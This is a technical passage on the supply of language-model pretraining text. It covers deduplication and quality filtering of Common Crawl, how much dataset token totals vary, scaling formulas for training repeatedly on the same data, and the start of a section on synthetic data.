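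Quality classifiers also differ in which text they score highly. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared ten classifiers' scores for pages from the same crawl. The classifier used for DCLM, an open dataset described below, gave the median non-English site 0.29 out of 1 and the median English site 0.0005. One of the classifiers for Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered version of Common Crawl, scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites.

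### What counts as a copy

To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the full text of each page. Identical pages have identical hashes, so the program keeps one page per hash. This takes little compute, and it removed 67% of the pages that had passed Dolma 3's rules. Builders can also keep one page per web address. *Dolma* (2024) reports that this step removed 53.2% of documents from the first version of Dolma, and that a search for identical text then removed 14.9% of the remainder.

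A changed date or a new footer is enough to defeat an exact match, so builders also look for near copies, usually with a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long. MinHash instead runs each page's sequences through a hash function and records only the smallest result, which matches between two pages with probability s. The FineWeb team used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as copies if all eight results agreed in at least one group:

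P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The probability P that the program flags a pair of pages is 5% if they share half their sequences, 77% if they share three-quarters, and 99.96% if they share nine-tenths.

FineWeb's program also puts pages A, B and C in one cluster if A matches B and B matches C, and keeps only one of them, even if A and C don't match. The Olmo team checked the pairs within each cluster directly. After exact copies were gone, removing near copies cut Dolma 3 by 23% and CuraWeb by 66%. Part of that difference may be because the Olmo team split its pages into 32 parts and searched each part separately, which misses near copies in different parts.

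Substring deduplication removes passages, such as licence texts and cookie notices, that are repeated across otherwise different pages. RefinedWeb's builders cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that matched another exactly. Dolma 3's builders set the minimum at 500 bytes and kept at least one occurrence of each passage. This removed 14% of the text but only reduced the number of pages from 9.8 to 9.7 billion, so a yield counted in pages would leave out nearly all of the loss.

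Some repetition escapes all these methods. Li and colleagues found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built from one template, such as salary calculators that differ only in the state and the numbers. They used numerical representations from a language model to compare pages by meaning, and removed another 19%. This method is less reliable and removes some distinct text. When they had GPT-4o judge pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, it judged that 37.5% were not duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a page lowered the error rate to 28%.

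### One crawl at a time, or all crawls together

Common Crawl revisits many of the same pages in each crawl. Suppose every crawl fetches ten pages. Five are permanent pages that never change, two are mirror copies of one of those five, and three are new pages that disappear before the next crawl.

| Pages counted | 1 crawl | 4 crawls | 96 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page fetched | 10 | 40 | 960 |
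| Copies removed within each crawl | 8 | 32 | 768 |
| Copies removed across all crawls | 8 | 17 | 293 |

When builders remove copies only within each crawl, every crawl adds eight pages to the total, though only three are new. The total therefore depends on how often the crawler has run as well as how much people have written.

After basic filtering, the 96 crawls behind FineWeb held 36 trillion tokens. Removing near copies within each crawl left 20 trillion, and removing them across all crawls left 4 trillion. This choice is a single program setting, but the fivefold difference shifts a forecast of when data runs short by 1.8 years.

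Estimates of Common Crawl's own size have the same ambiguity. DCLM's builders extracted a pool of 240 trillion tokens from crawls before 2023, but Villalobos and colleagues put the whole of Common Crawl at 130 trillion. Their figure matches 75 billion unique addresses at 7,000 bytes a page and four bytes a token, so it seems to count each address once, while the DCLM pool includes every visit to an address.

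FineWeb's builders removed copies within each crawl, not across all crawls, because the resulting larger dataset trained better models. They tested this by training models on 350 billion tokens from each version. Models trained on the version with copies removed across all crawls were barely better than models trained with every copy left in, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb. When copies were removed only within each crawl, the models performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb.

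To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a crawl from 2013. They had removed copies starting with the newest crawl and working backwards, so the 2013 crawl kept only the pages that no later crawl contained, which came to 31 billion tokens. A model trained on these pages did worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens drawn from the removed pages. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Pages that stay online for years tend to be better than pages that vanish, and the procedure had removed the long-lasting pages from the old crawls.

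The experiment is less informative about how much repetition harms training. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of the 20 trillion, so even a page with a copy in all 96 crawls would appear in it fewer than two times on average. A developer who trains on the whole dataset could read that page 96 times. The comparison mainly shows which pages are worth including. The number of unique tokens is closer to 4 trillion than to 20 trillion, so a forecaster who adds an allowance for repeated training to FineWeb's published total counts some of the repetition twice.

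Other builders have also left many copies in without obvious harm. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, reports that running MinHash across finished datasets would have removed another 45% of the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb and 43% of the first Dolma. The team had already removed near copies from the RefinedWeb reproduction, but only within each of 16 separate parts. They suggest two explanations: perhaps only very large numbers of copies hurt a model, or perhaps a search across the whole dataset also removes a lot of good text.

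In the RefinedWeb paper, by contrast, removing copies helped. Penedo and colleagues removed them from four existing datasets, and average scores on their small test suite rose in every case. The gain was 0.2 points for C4, which lost 8% of its text, and 2.9 points for a version of OSCAR that had never had its copies removed, which lost 61%. The two sets of findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from breaking up enormous clusters of copies, as FineWeb's builders suspect. The Olmo team removed as many copies as possible and then deliberately repeated the best pages, so that the classifier's scores determine which text appears more than once.

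### One archive, many totals

| Dataset | Starting point | Removal of copies | Selection for quality | Tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, 2023 | Common Crawl | Near copies and passages in 100 parts; repeated addresses across parts | Rules | 5 |
| FineWeb, 2024 | 96 crawls | Near copies within each crawl | Rules | 15 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 2024 | FineWeb | As FineWeb | Classifier for educational text | 1.3 |
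| DCLM-Baseline, 2024 | Crawls before 2023, 240 trillion tokens | Fast approximate matching | Rules and a classifier | 3.8 |
| Dolma 3 web pool, 2025 | 104 crawls, 252.6 billion pages | Exact copies, near copies and passages | Rules | 8.1 |
| CuraWeb, 2026 | Crawls from 2013 to 2024, 184.9 billion pages | Exact copies, near copies and templates | Looser rules, model scores and sampling | 2 |

These totals don't measure how much usable English text Common Crawl contains. CuraWeb's builders, for example, had 6.4 billion pages left after removing copies, and sampled from them to fit a fixed number of tokens. RefinedWeb's builders aimed from the start for 3 to 6 trillion tokens, which they thought models of 40 to 200 billion parameters would need. They got 5 trillion by keeping about 12% of the original crawl.

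RefinedWeb showed that developers could train good models without the books, papers and other hand-picked sources they had thought necessary. Penedo and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tasks. Training on the Pile, a collection with many hand-picked sources, gave 53.4%. Web text with only the language filter gave 52.7%, the filtering rules raised this to 54.3%, and removing copies raised it to 56.2%. This result led Villalobos and colleagues to count filtered web pages as high-quality text.

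FineWeb keeps growing as Common Crawl adds crawls. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion tokens. The paper also reports about 200 billion tokens from a single crawl processed with similar steps but no quality filter. This agrees with FineWeb's average of 208 billion tokens per crawl (20 trillion from 96 crawls). But much of each new crawl repeats older ones, so FineWeb's growth overstates the growth of the stock.

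Adding these datasets together would count many pages twice, because they share a source. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully documented training run, notes that its builders combined DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu without removing the overlap. The two total 5.1 trillion tokens, but as little as 3.8 trillion of that could be distinct text. The same caution applies to larger mixtures, such as the English web corpus in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which holds about 9.1 trillion tokens from several collections. The largest of these is a recent version of Nemotron-CC.

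### Strict filters suit short training runs

How much text a developer should keep depends on how much the model will be trained on. The table shows how many passes over the remaining text each training run would need. The rows for English and for RefinedWeb's rules estimate the remaining text by multiplying DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens by the shares that Mohri and colleagues measured. The last row uses DCLM-Baseline's published size. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion is the effective stock in the 2024 forecast.

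| Filter | Tokens left, trillions | Passes for 15 trillion | Passes for 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| English only | 68 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 31 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 3.9 | 79 |

The counts for the first three rows include copies. Even the strictest filter leaves enough text to train on as many tokens as Llama 3 did in about four passes. Training on 300 trillion tokens would require 79 passes, and Lovelace and colleagues find that each extra pass does more harm when there is less unique text.

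In an experiment at Apple, a looser filter overtook a stricter one as training went on. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ranked pages with DCLM's classifier and mixed the best ones into ordinary web text. They set the top 1% at 26 million tokens and tried cut-offs of 1, 5, 10 and 20%. The top 5% gave the lowest loss at first, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens of training. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. The top 1% did worse even though they measured loss on the examples of good text used to train the classifier, which should have favoured the strictest cut-off.

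*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar trend for a filter that selects pages resembling benchmark questions. The best share to keep rose in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.14 for a pool filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, and 0.25 for Nemotron-CC. At 10^23 FLOP, the best share on the fitted curves is the top 10% of the first pool and the top 30% of the second. Extrapolated, the Nemotron-CC curve reaches 100% at about 10^25 FLOP, so a developer with more computation than that would drop this filter.

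*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, reports no clear trend in the best cut-off as computation increases, after allowing for random variation across runs with many cut-offs, model sizes and training lengths. The researchers suspect that the benchmark-matching result depends on extrapolation. Their doubt applies more to the fitted curves than to the Apple experiment, where repetition explains the switch.

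Mohri and colleagues tested whether models do better with no filter at all. They drew 670 million tokens at random from DCLM's pool, applied five increasingly strict filters, and trained models on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version until further training stopped helping. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, which included spam and pages in other languages. Even pages with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model once training was long enough, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

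The advantage of filtering lasts longer when there is more text. For models with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect the crossover at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 20 times the compute of the training run at which Villalobos and colleagues expect full utilisation, so filtering would still help at that date. However, the extrapolation is to a pool 24,000 times the size of the 10-billion-token one, and the experiments used only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

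The team behind the Korean model A.X K2 reported that it revised its filters to suit a tighter compute budget and made them stricter from one stage of training to the next.

### The claim that the best tenth is enough

The low end of the 10 to 40% range came partly from *When Less is More* (2023), in which Marion, Wang and colleagues ranked text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. They then trained models on the most predictable, middle or least predictable part. The best run kept the middle 50%, removing both the most predictable text, such as boilerplate, and the least predictable. The resulting model's perplexity was about 1% lower than that of a model trained on all the text. Keeping the middle 30% did nearly as well.

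Villalobos and colleagues state in a footnote that the best subset in the study by Marion and colleagues was 10% of the original crawl. They say that ordinary filters had first cut the crawl to 20% of its size, and that training on half of what was left worked best. But Marion and colleagues describe the 20% as a random sample, which they took because training on the full crawl would have cost too much. They found that half of some already filtered text was enough, but this doesn't show what share of a raw crawl is usable.

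The finding also comes from one training budget. The main experiments trained models of 124 million parameters on 33 billion tokens, so models given only the best half of the text saw it about nine times. In a test with 1.5 billion parameters, discarding text at random sometimes gave better results than keeping all of it, so gains of 1 or 2% may not mean much.

Builders' actual choices also support the 10 to 40% range, though they extend beyond it at both ends. RefinedWeb's rules keep 46% of English text and DCLM-Baseline keeps 7%, according to the shares in Mohri and colleagues. The difference between 7% and 46% shifts the forecast by 2.1 years. A forecast for a date when text is scarce should lean towards the higher share, because developers short of text have reason to loosen their filters.

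### More text from the same documents

Better extraction can enlarge the stock of usable text without anyone writing more. The Olmo team collected 238 million PDF files, mostly from academic sites, and converted them with a model that reads the page image as well as any stored text. After language checks, spam checks and extraction, 160 million files were left. Removing near copies took out only 2.3%, because papers have far fewer copies than web pages. Filters for personal information and quality reduced the collection to 108 million files, and the final pool held 972 billion tokens. The average file was eleven times as long as the average web page.

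PDFs add 12% to Dolma 3's web pool, which would move a forecast date by less than two months. Their share grows after quality selection, because the final mix uses 83% of the PDFs but only a third of the web pages. The 805 billion PDF tokens in the mix add 30% to its roughly 2.7 trillion unique web tokens, which would move the date by almost four months.

*olmOCR* (2025) reports that its tool converts PDFs to text for less than $190 per million pages, a thirty-second of the price of using GPT-4o. At 500 tokens a page, a trillion tokens would cost under $400,000. Dataset builders can also get more from web pages already in Common Crawl. Dolma 3 includes 34 billion tokens from FineMath, whose builders re-extracted mathematical pages from the archive to preserve the formulas.

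### Pages the crawler never fetched

Every yield above is a share of what Common Crawl collected. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, compared the addresses its crawler knew with those it had fetched. Across 5.7 million sites, the share of a site that the crawler had fetched was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the site's pages (−0.08). In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages from each site and then concentrated on the best sites found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that treated all sites alike.

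The pages known to be missing would add little text, though. Ostendorff estimates that each crawl leaves tens of millions of high-quality pages unfetched at addresses the crawler already knows, assuming that unfetched pages are as good as fetched pages from the same sites. At the average page length in Dolma 3, 50 million pages would hold about 42 billion tokens, or 0.5% of Dolma 3's web pool. This estimate excludes pages whose addresses the crawler has never found. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web is about four times as large as Common Crawl, and no dataset built from Common Crawl can show how much of the rest would pass a filter.

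## Training experiments on repeated data

Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the data stock by up to five to allow for repeated training. Whether a factor of five is reasonable depends on how much a model learns from training on the same page a second or tenth time. Experimenters measure this in fresh-equivalent tokens, the number of new tokens that would teach the model as much.

### What a second reading is worth

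Experimenters first train models of various sizes on new text, one pass each, and fit the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to the results. They then train other models for several passes over a smaller dataset and use the fitted formula to estimate how many new tokens would have brought the same model to the same loss. If four passes over 1 billion tokens reach the same loss as one pass over 3.5 billion, the three repeated passes were equivalent to 2.5 billion new tokens, or 0.83 new tokens for each repeated one.

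In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

D_eff, the effective amount of data, replaces the token count in the loss formula. It depends on U, the number of unique tokens; r, the number of passes after the first; and R*, a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first repeat counts almost in full, each later one counts for less, and D_eff never exceeds U × (1 + R*). *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding: training for up to four epochs did almost no harm with the models and data that Muennighoff and colleagues used. After that, the returns fell quickly.

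Lovelace and colleagues estimated R* for several sets of training runs. One set used strong weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The table converts each R* into the amount of new text equivalent to the passes, as a multiple of the unique text.

| Training runs | R* | 4 passes | 16 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, standard weight decay | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
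| FineWeb, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |

The estimates agree closely on the effect of four passes, but the highest ceiling is almost three times the lowest. By this formula, Epoch AI's fivefold allowance looks modest, since a developer would reach it in five to seven passes.

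### When further passes do harm

The formula allows for an extra pass that adds nothing, but not for one that makes the model worse. Real models can get worse because they overfit, which means they memorise the training text and become less able to predict anything else. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. As they added passes, its loss on new text fell at first and then rose. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting their formula.

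On the FineWeb runs with standard weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues found that the formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among models trained for more than one pass. The predictions were most over-optimistic when a large model had made many passes over little text. Their own formula counts every repeated token as new and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + r))^b + P × r × N/U

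The last term grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text. The constant P measures how sensitive a given training method is to repetition. This version explained 95% of the variation. A version with four constants, in which each extra pass does more damage than the one before, explained 99%.

The choice of formula affects which model a developer should build. Lovelace and colleagues calculated the best model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP under each of the three formulas, then trained all three models.

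| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes over the data than Lovelace and colleagues, who traced the disagreement to the constants in the basic loss formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these constants from earlier experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. With them, the formula explained only 71% of the variation even among single-pass runs, which repeat no data. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the right runs, it explained 99%, and Muennighoff and colleagues' full formula also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

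The new formula is based on training runs on repeated data, using models of 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million unique tokens for up to 16 passes. Some of the models used to test its predictions were larger, with up to 5 billion parameters.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also found that larger models tolerate less repetition. They mixed a specialist collection of 100 million tokens with general web text, with the collection always making up 80% of the training data. On Wikipedia text, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes than with 24, but the reverse was true at 80 million parameters. On Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical collection, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss 0.52 lower than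 16 passes did, with half as much training.

In these experiments the model grew while the specialist text stayed the same size, so the ratio N/U in the penalty rose. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study that kept the number of tokens per parameter constant and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. A forecaster who claims that larger models tolerate less repetition therefore needs to say whether the text grows too.

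### A ceiling that falls as models grow

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the curve that Muennighoff and colleagues had proposed but let its ceiling vary:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

D is the number of unique tokens, N is the number of parameters, and K, ρ and σ are constants. The team trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. For repetition, the best fit was ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Both exponents are negative, so repeats become less useful as models grow and as each parameter gets more text. Using a constant R* increased the prediction error on runs left out of the fit by about 40%.

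Consider a model with a trillion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter:

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln(20) − 0.41 × ln(10^12) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 11.33 = −1.66

R* is then about 0.19. The 20 trillion unique tokens are therefore worth at most 1.19 times their number, or about 24 trillion, however many times the developer repeats them. The next table gives results for other sizes. For comparison, its last column shows the maximum from repetition under the four-constant formula from Lovelace and colleagues, with standard weight decay and the best number of passes.

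| Parameters | Unique tokens | R* | Stock multiplier, 1 + R* | Multiplier, Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The first row is for the largest model size that Qin and colleagues trained, and its multiplier of five equals Epoch AI's upper allowance for repetition. An allowance that large therefore suits the small models that researchers can afford to experiment on. For a model with a trillion parameters, repetition would increase the stock of data by either about a fifth or nothing.

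Every row after the first is extrapolated from published constants, not measured. A trillion parameters is more than 1,600 times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The 95% intervals are wide: 9.7 to 13.5 for the logarithm of K, −0.71 to −0.15 for ρ, and −0.55 to −0.35 for σ. The three constants depend on one another, so combining their extreme values would exaggerate the uncertainty. If we hold R* fixed at 100 million parameters, well inside the tested range, and vary only σ across its interval, the multiplier ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 at 100 billion parameters and from 1.05 to 1.3 at a trillion.

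Qin and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the two smallest model sizes and predicting the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%. At a loss of 3, that is 0.24, which is larger than many of the gains and losses from repetition in these experiments, though they describe the result as a clean transfer. They had dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs. With those runs included, σ is −0.63, which would make the value of repeats fall even faster with model size.

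Two formulas with different shapes, fitted to different runs, give similar multipliers, which is reassuring. The agreement depends on the version of the penalty, though. The version with one constant fits the small models nearly as well but gives multipliers of 2.5 at 100 billion parameters and 1.5 at a trillion.

Forecasters care most about the multiplier for the whole stock, which Epoch AI estimates at about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Because ρ and σ are almost equal, model size nearly cancels out of the formula when the text is fixed, so R* depends almost entirely on the number of unique tokens. This cancellation may be a coincidence, given how uncertain ρ is. For 100 trillion tokens, R* is about 0.1, which gives a multiplier of about 1.1. Using that instead of Epoch AI's middle value of about three would bring full utilisation forward by a little over a year.

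Studies disagree on the sign of ρ. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that R_c, its measure of how much repetition a model can use, rises with unique text per parameter, from 4.0 to 5.3 at up to 20 tokens per parameter to between 10.0 and 11.8 at 300. In the fit by Qin and colleagues, R* falls by two-thirds between 20 and 300 tokens per parameter. The difference matters for forecasts because developers often overtrain, and the two results disagree on whether an overtrained model gains more or less from repeats.

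*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* also found that an additive penalty fitted all its runs, whereas the kind of formula Qin and colleagues use could not fit some of them. Such a formula gives each repeated token a value between zero and one, so it cannot describe repeats that make a model worse. At 5 to 10 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth about 0.6 of a new one over four passes but at most 0.1 over eight. Four passes over a dataset were therefore worth about 2.8 datasets of new text, and eight passes were worth at most 1.7.

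In experiments by Qin and colleagues, paraphrasing documents gave a higher ceiling than repeating them exactly only for small models. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or mathematics. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases had the higher ceiling for models of up to about 50 million parameters, and exact repetition had the higher one from about 190 million. At 600 million parameters, the fitted R* is 0.7 for paraphrases and 4.0 for repetition. They extrapolate that paraphrasing would be ineffective from 7 billion parameters. However, they used only one rewriting model, and it was larger than every model they trained on its output. The smallest models may have benefited from learning from a better model, an advantage that would be smaller for larger models. Experiments with other rewriting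 methods have had better results at larger sizes.

### Getting more out of a fixed dataset

All these ceilings and penalties depend on how the model is trained. Lovelace and colleagues found that P hardly depends on the text, since switching from FineWeb to the more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu changed it by 5%. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by 97%.

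A model trained for a single pass does worse with strong weight decay, so strong weight decay helps only when text is scarce and computation plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best model with standard weight decay had 3 billion parameters, trained for two passes and reached a perplexity of 23.1. With strong weight decay, a model with 1 billion parameters trained for six passes and reached 20.3.

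Strong weight decay looks like a poor choice at the largest model sizes. For a trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the four-constant formula gives a multiplier of 4.9 with strong weight decay, compared with 1.0 with standard weight decay. But the fitted loss floor E is also 0.2 higher. The total reducible loss at that size would be only about 0.07 with standard weight decay, so the higher floor would outweigh any improvement from repeating data.

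This calculation takes the fitted floors literally, but the floors may partly reflect how Lovelace and colleagues ran the experiment, changing the weight decay while keeping the learning rate and other settings constant. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that formulas fitted this way produce suboptimal recommendations because the best settings change with scale.

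Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on computation. They tuned the settings for each model size and measured each method by how much text a well-tuned standard recipe would need to match it. The standard recipe already repeats its data, so any gain is beyond what ordinary repetition provides.

| Method | Gain, as a multiple of the data |
|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, tuned weight decay | 2.09 |
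| The same method, extrapolated to an infinitely large model | 2.29 |
| Five such models together, settings retuned | 3.75 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 |

The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value. The last two rows use an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles take more compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters on the original text plus text that an ensemble of eight had written, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

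They repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same gains at any scale. A stock of 100 trillion tokens is more than 60,000 times the size of their largest dataset. This prediction also conflicts with the falling ceiling that Qin and colleagues found, unless better methods happen to offset the fall.

Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but much of the gain did not come from repetition. On the 4 billion tokens, the original settings gave 30.6%. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised this to 34.5%, repeated passes added 1.3 points, and the ensemble added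 4.8. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used none of these changes.

The Slowrun benchmark is a contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited computation and time, and the lowest loss on new text wins (*q0*, 2026). An entry's data efficiency is the amount of text a reference set of models needs to reach the same loss, divided by 100 million. The starting method in *q0* matches the reference at 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain. Small improvements in loss change this score a lot because the reference curve is nearly flat near 1 billion tokens. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers the reference loss by only 0.08, so the same reduction raises an entrant's score from 10 to 14. Kim and colleagues compared their models with a carefully tuned recipe, so their 3.75 is not directly comparable to a Slowrun score of 10.

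A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has blanked out at random, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The blanks fall in different places on each pass, so the model gets a new task each time it sees the same page. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to more than 20,000 runs and predicted that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. They warn that the formula tends to overestimate the number of passes. The later passes may also add very little, so the stock of usable text can't simply be multiplied by 1,100. In a single pass, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones for the same amount of computation.

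The predicted number of passes falls with scale here too. At ten tokens per parameter, it is 641 for models with a billion parameters, 447 for 10 billion and 151 for 10 trillion.

Much of the apparent advantage of diffusion models came from comparing them with badly tuned ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, which is roughly a tie because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss.

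Randomly blanking out parts of the text still helps a little. Xu and colleagues added an exercise with partly blanked text to the training of ordinary models, and estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The exercise requires extra computation because the model has to process each passage twice.

Their results also support the view that model size matters when unique text is limited, even if every model is well tuned. They tuned the number of passes, weight decay and learning rate for each of 20 combinations of model size and dataset size. Having less unique text increased the loss more for larger models, across sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues adds separate terms for model size and dataset size, so it predicts the same increase for every model size.

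A developer could also spend the computation on artificial sequences instead of repeats. Stern and colleagues tried brackets that must close in the right order, patterns from simple grid simulations, and lists of names and values to look up. With 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, more training on the real text gave a lower loss than any of these. At that budget, models of the size they used make only about three passes over the text, when repeats still help most, so the result doesn't show what would happen after 20 passes.

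### Testing whether data are binding

Qin and colleagues use their formula to define three regimes for a model of a given size. A developer can tell the regimes apart with two further training runs, one with more passes over the same text and one with more new text.

| Regime | More passes lower the loss | More new text lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | Yes | Yes |
| Data-bound | No | Yes |
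| Model-bound | No | No |

In the compute-bound regime, the developer can still benefit from more passes over its unique text. In the data-bound regime, further repetition no longer helps. In the model-bound regime, the model is too small to benefit from any more text, old or new. Qin and colleagues drew the predicted boundaries between these regimes for a model with 30 million parameters, and the measured losses levelled off where the formula predicted.

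The compute-bound regime shrinks as R* falls. At 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, repeats can add up to four times the value of the first pass. At a trillion parameters, by the same extrapolation as before, repeats can add at most a fifth of the first pass's value, so a model would become data-bound soon after that pass.

"Data-bound" in this sense is a weaker condition than data being a binding constraint, because Qin and colleagues hold model size fixed. When extra passes stop helping, a developer can still use more computation to train a larger model, as Lovelace and colleagues recommend, or an ensemble. Data are a binding constraint only if those options also fail. The full test therefore needs a third run, in which the developer uses the extra computation on the same text in the best known way.

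*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* provides measurements close to this test because it lets both model size and the number of passes vary. With 500 million unique tokens, a model of 164 million parameters reached the lowest loss after 5.3 passes, using 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that budget, even the best available combination of model size and passes gave a higher loss. A single compute-optimal pass over the same text would take 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP, so data became the limiting factor at about 35 times that amount. With 1 billion and 1.5 billion unique tokens, it did so at 33 and 30 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass.

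If the same factor held for the largest models and their training computation grew fourfold a year, more computation would stop helping about two and a half years after developers made one compute-optimal pass over all their text. The factor comes from models of a few hundred million parameters trained in one way. It would be higher with stronger regularisation or an ensemble, and lower if the ceiling fell.

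## Machine-written text as new supply and as contamination

Developers who have repeated their training text as often as is useful can use a model to generate more. They also collect machine-written text, or synthetic data, unintentionally, because people publish it on the websites that developers crawl. Synthetic data could therefore add to the stock of training data or make the stock of human writing look larger than it is.

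### Where new information could come from

| Method | What the developer does | Where new information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Has a model restate existing documents, for example as questions and answers | The source document, which is not new, and whatever the rewriting model adds from its own training |
| Generation from prompts | Gives a model a topic and asks for a textbook chapter or a story | The text that the generating model learned from |
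| Distillation | Trains a model on the output of a stronger one | Text that the stronger model learned from and the developer may not have |
| Checked solutions | Has a model attempt problems and keeps the answers that pass a test program or proof checker | The checker's verdicts, which no existing text contains |

Many projects combine these methods. When a strong model rewrites pages to train a weaker one, the process also involves some distillation, because the strong model may correct mistakes or add facts. Only checked solutions can add information that nobody has written down, but they only work in subjects where a program can judge the answer, mainly mathematics and code. Developers also use such checks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts.

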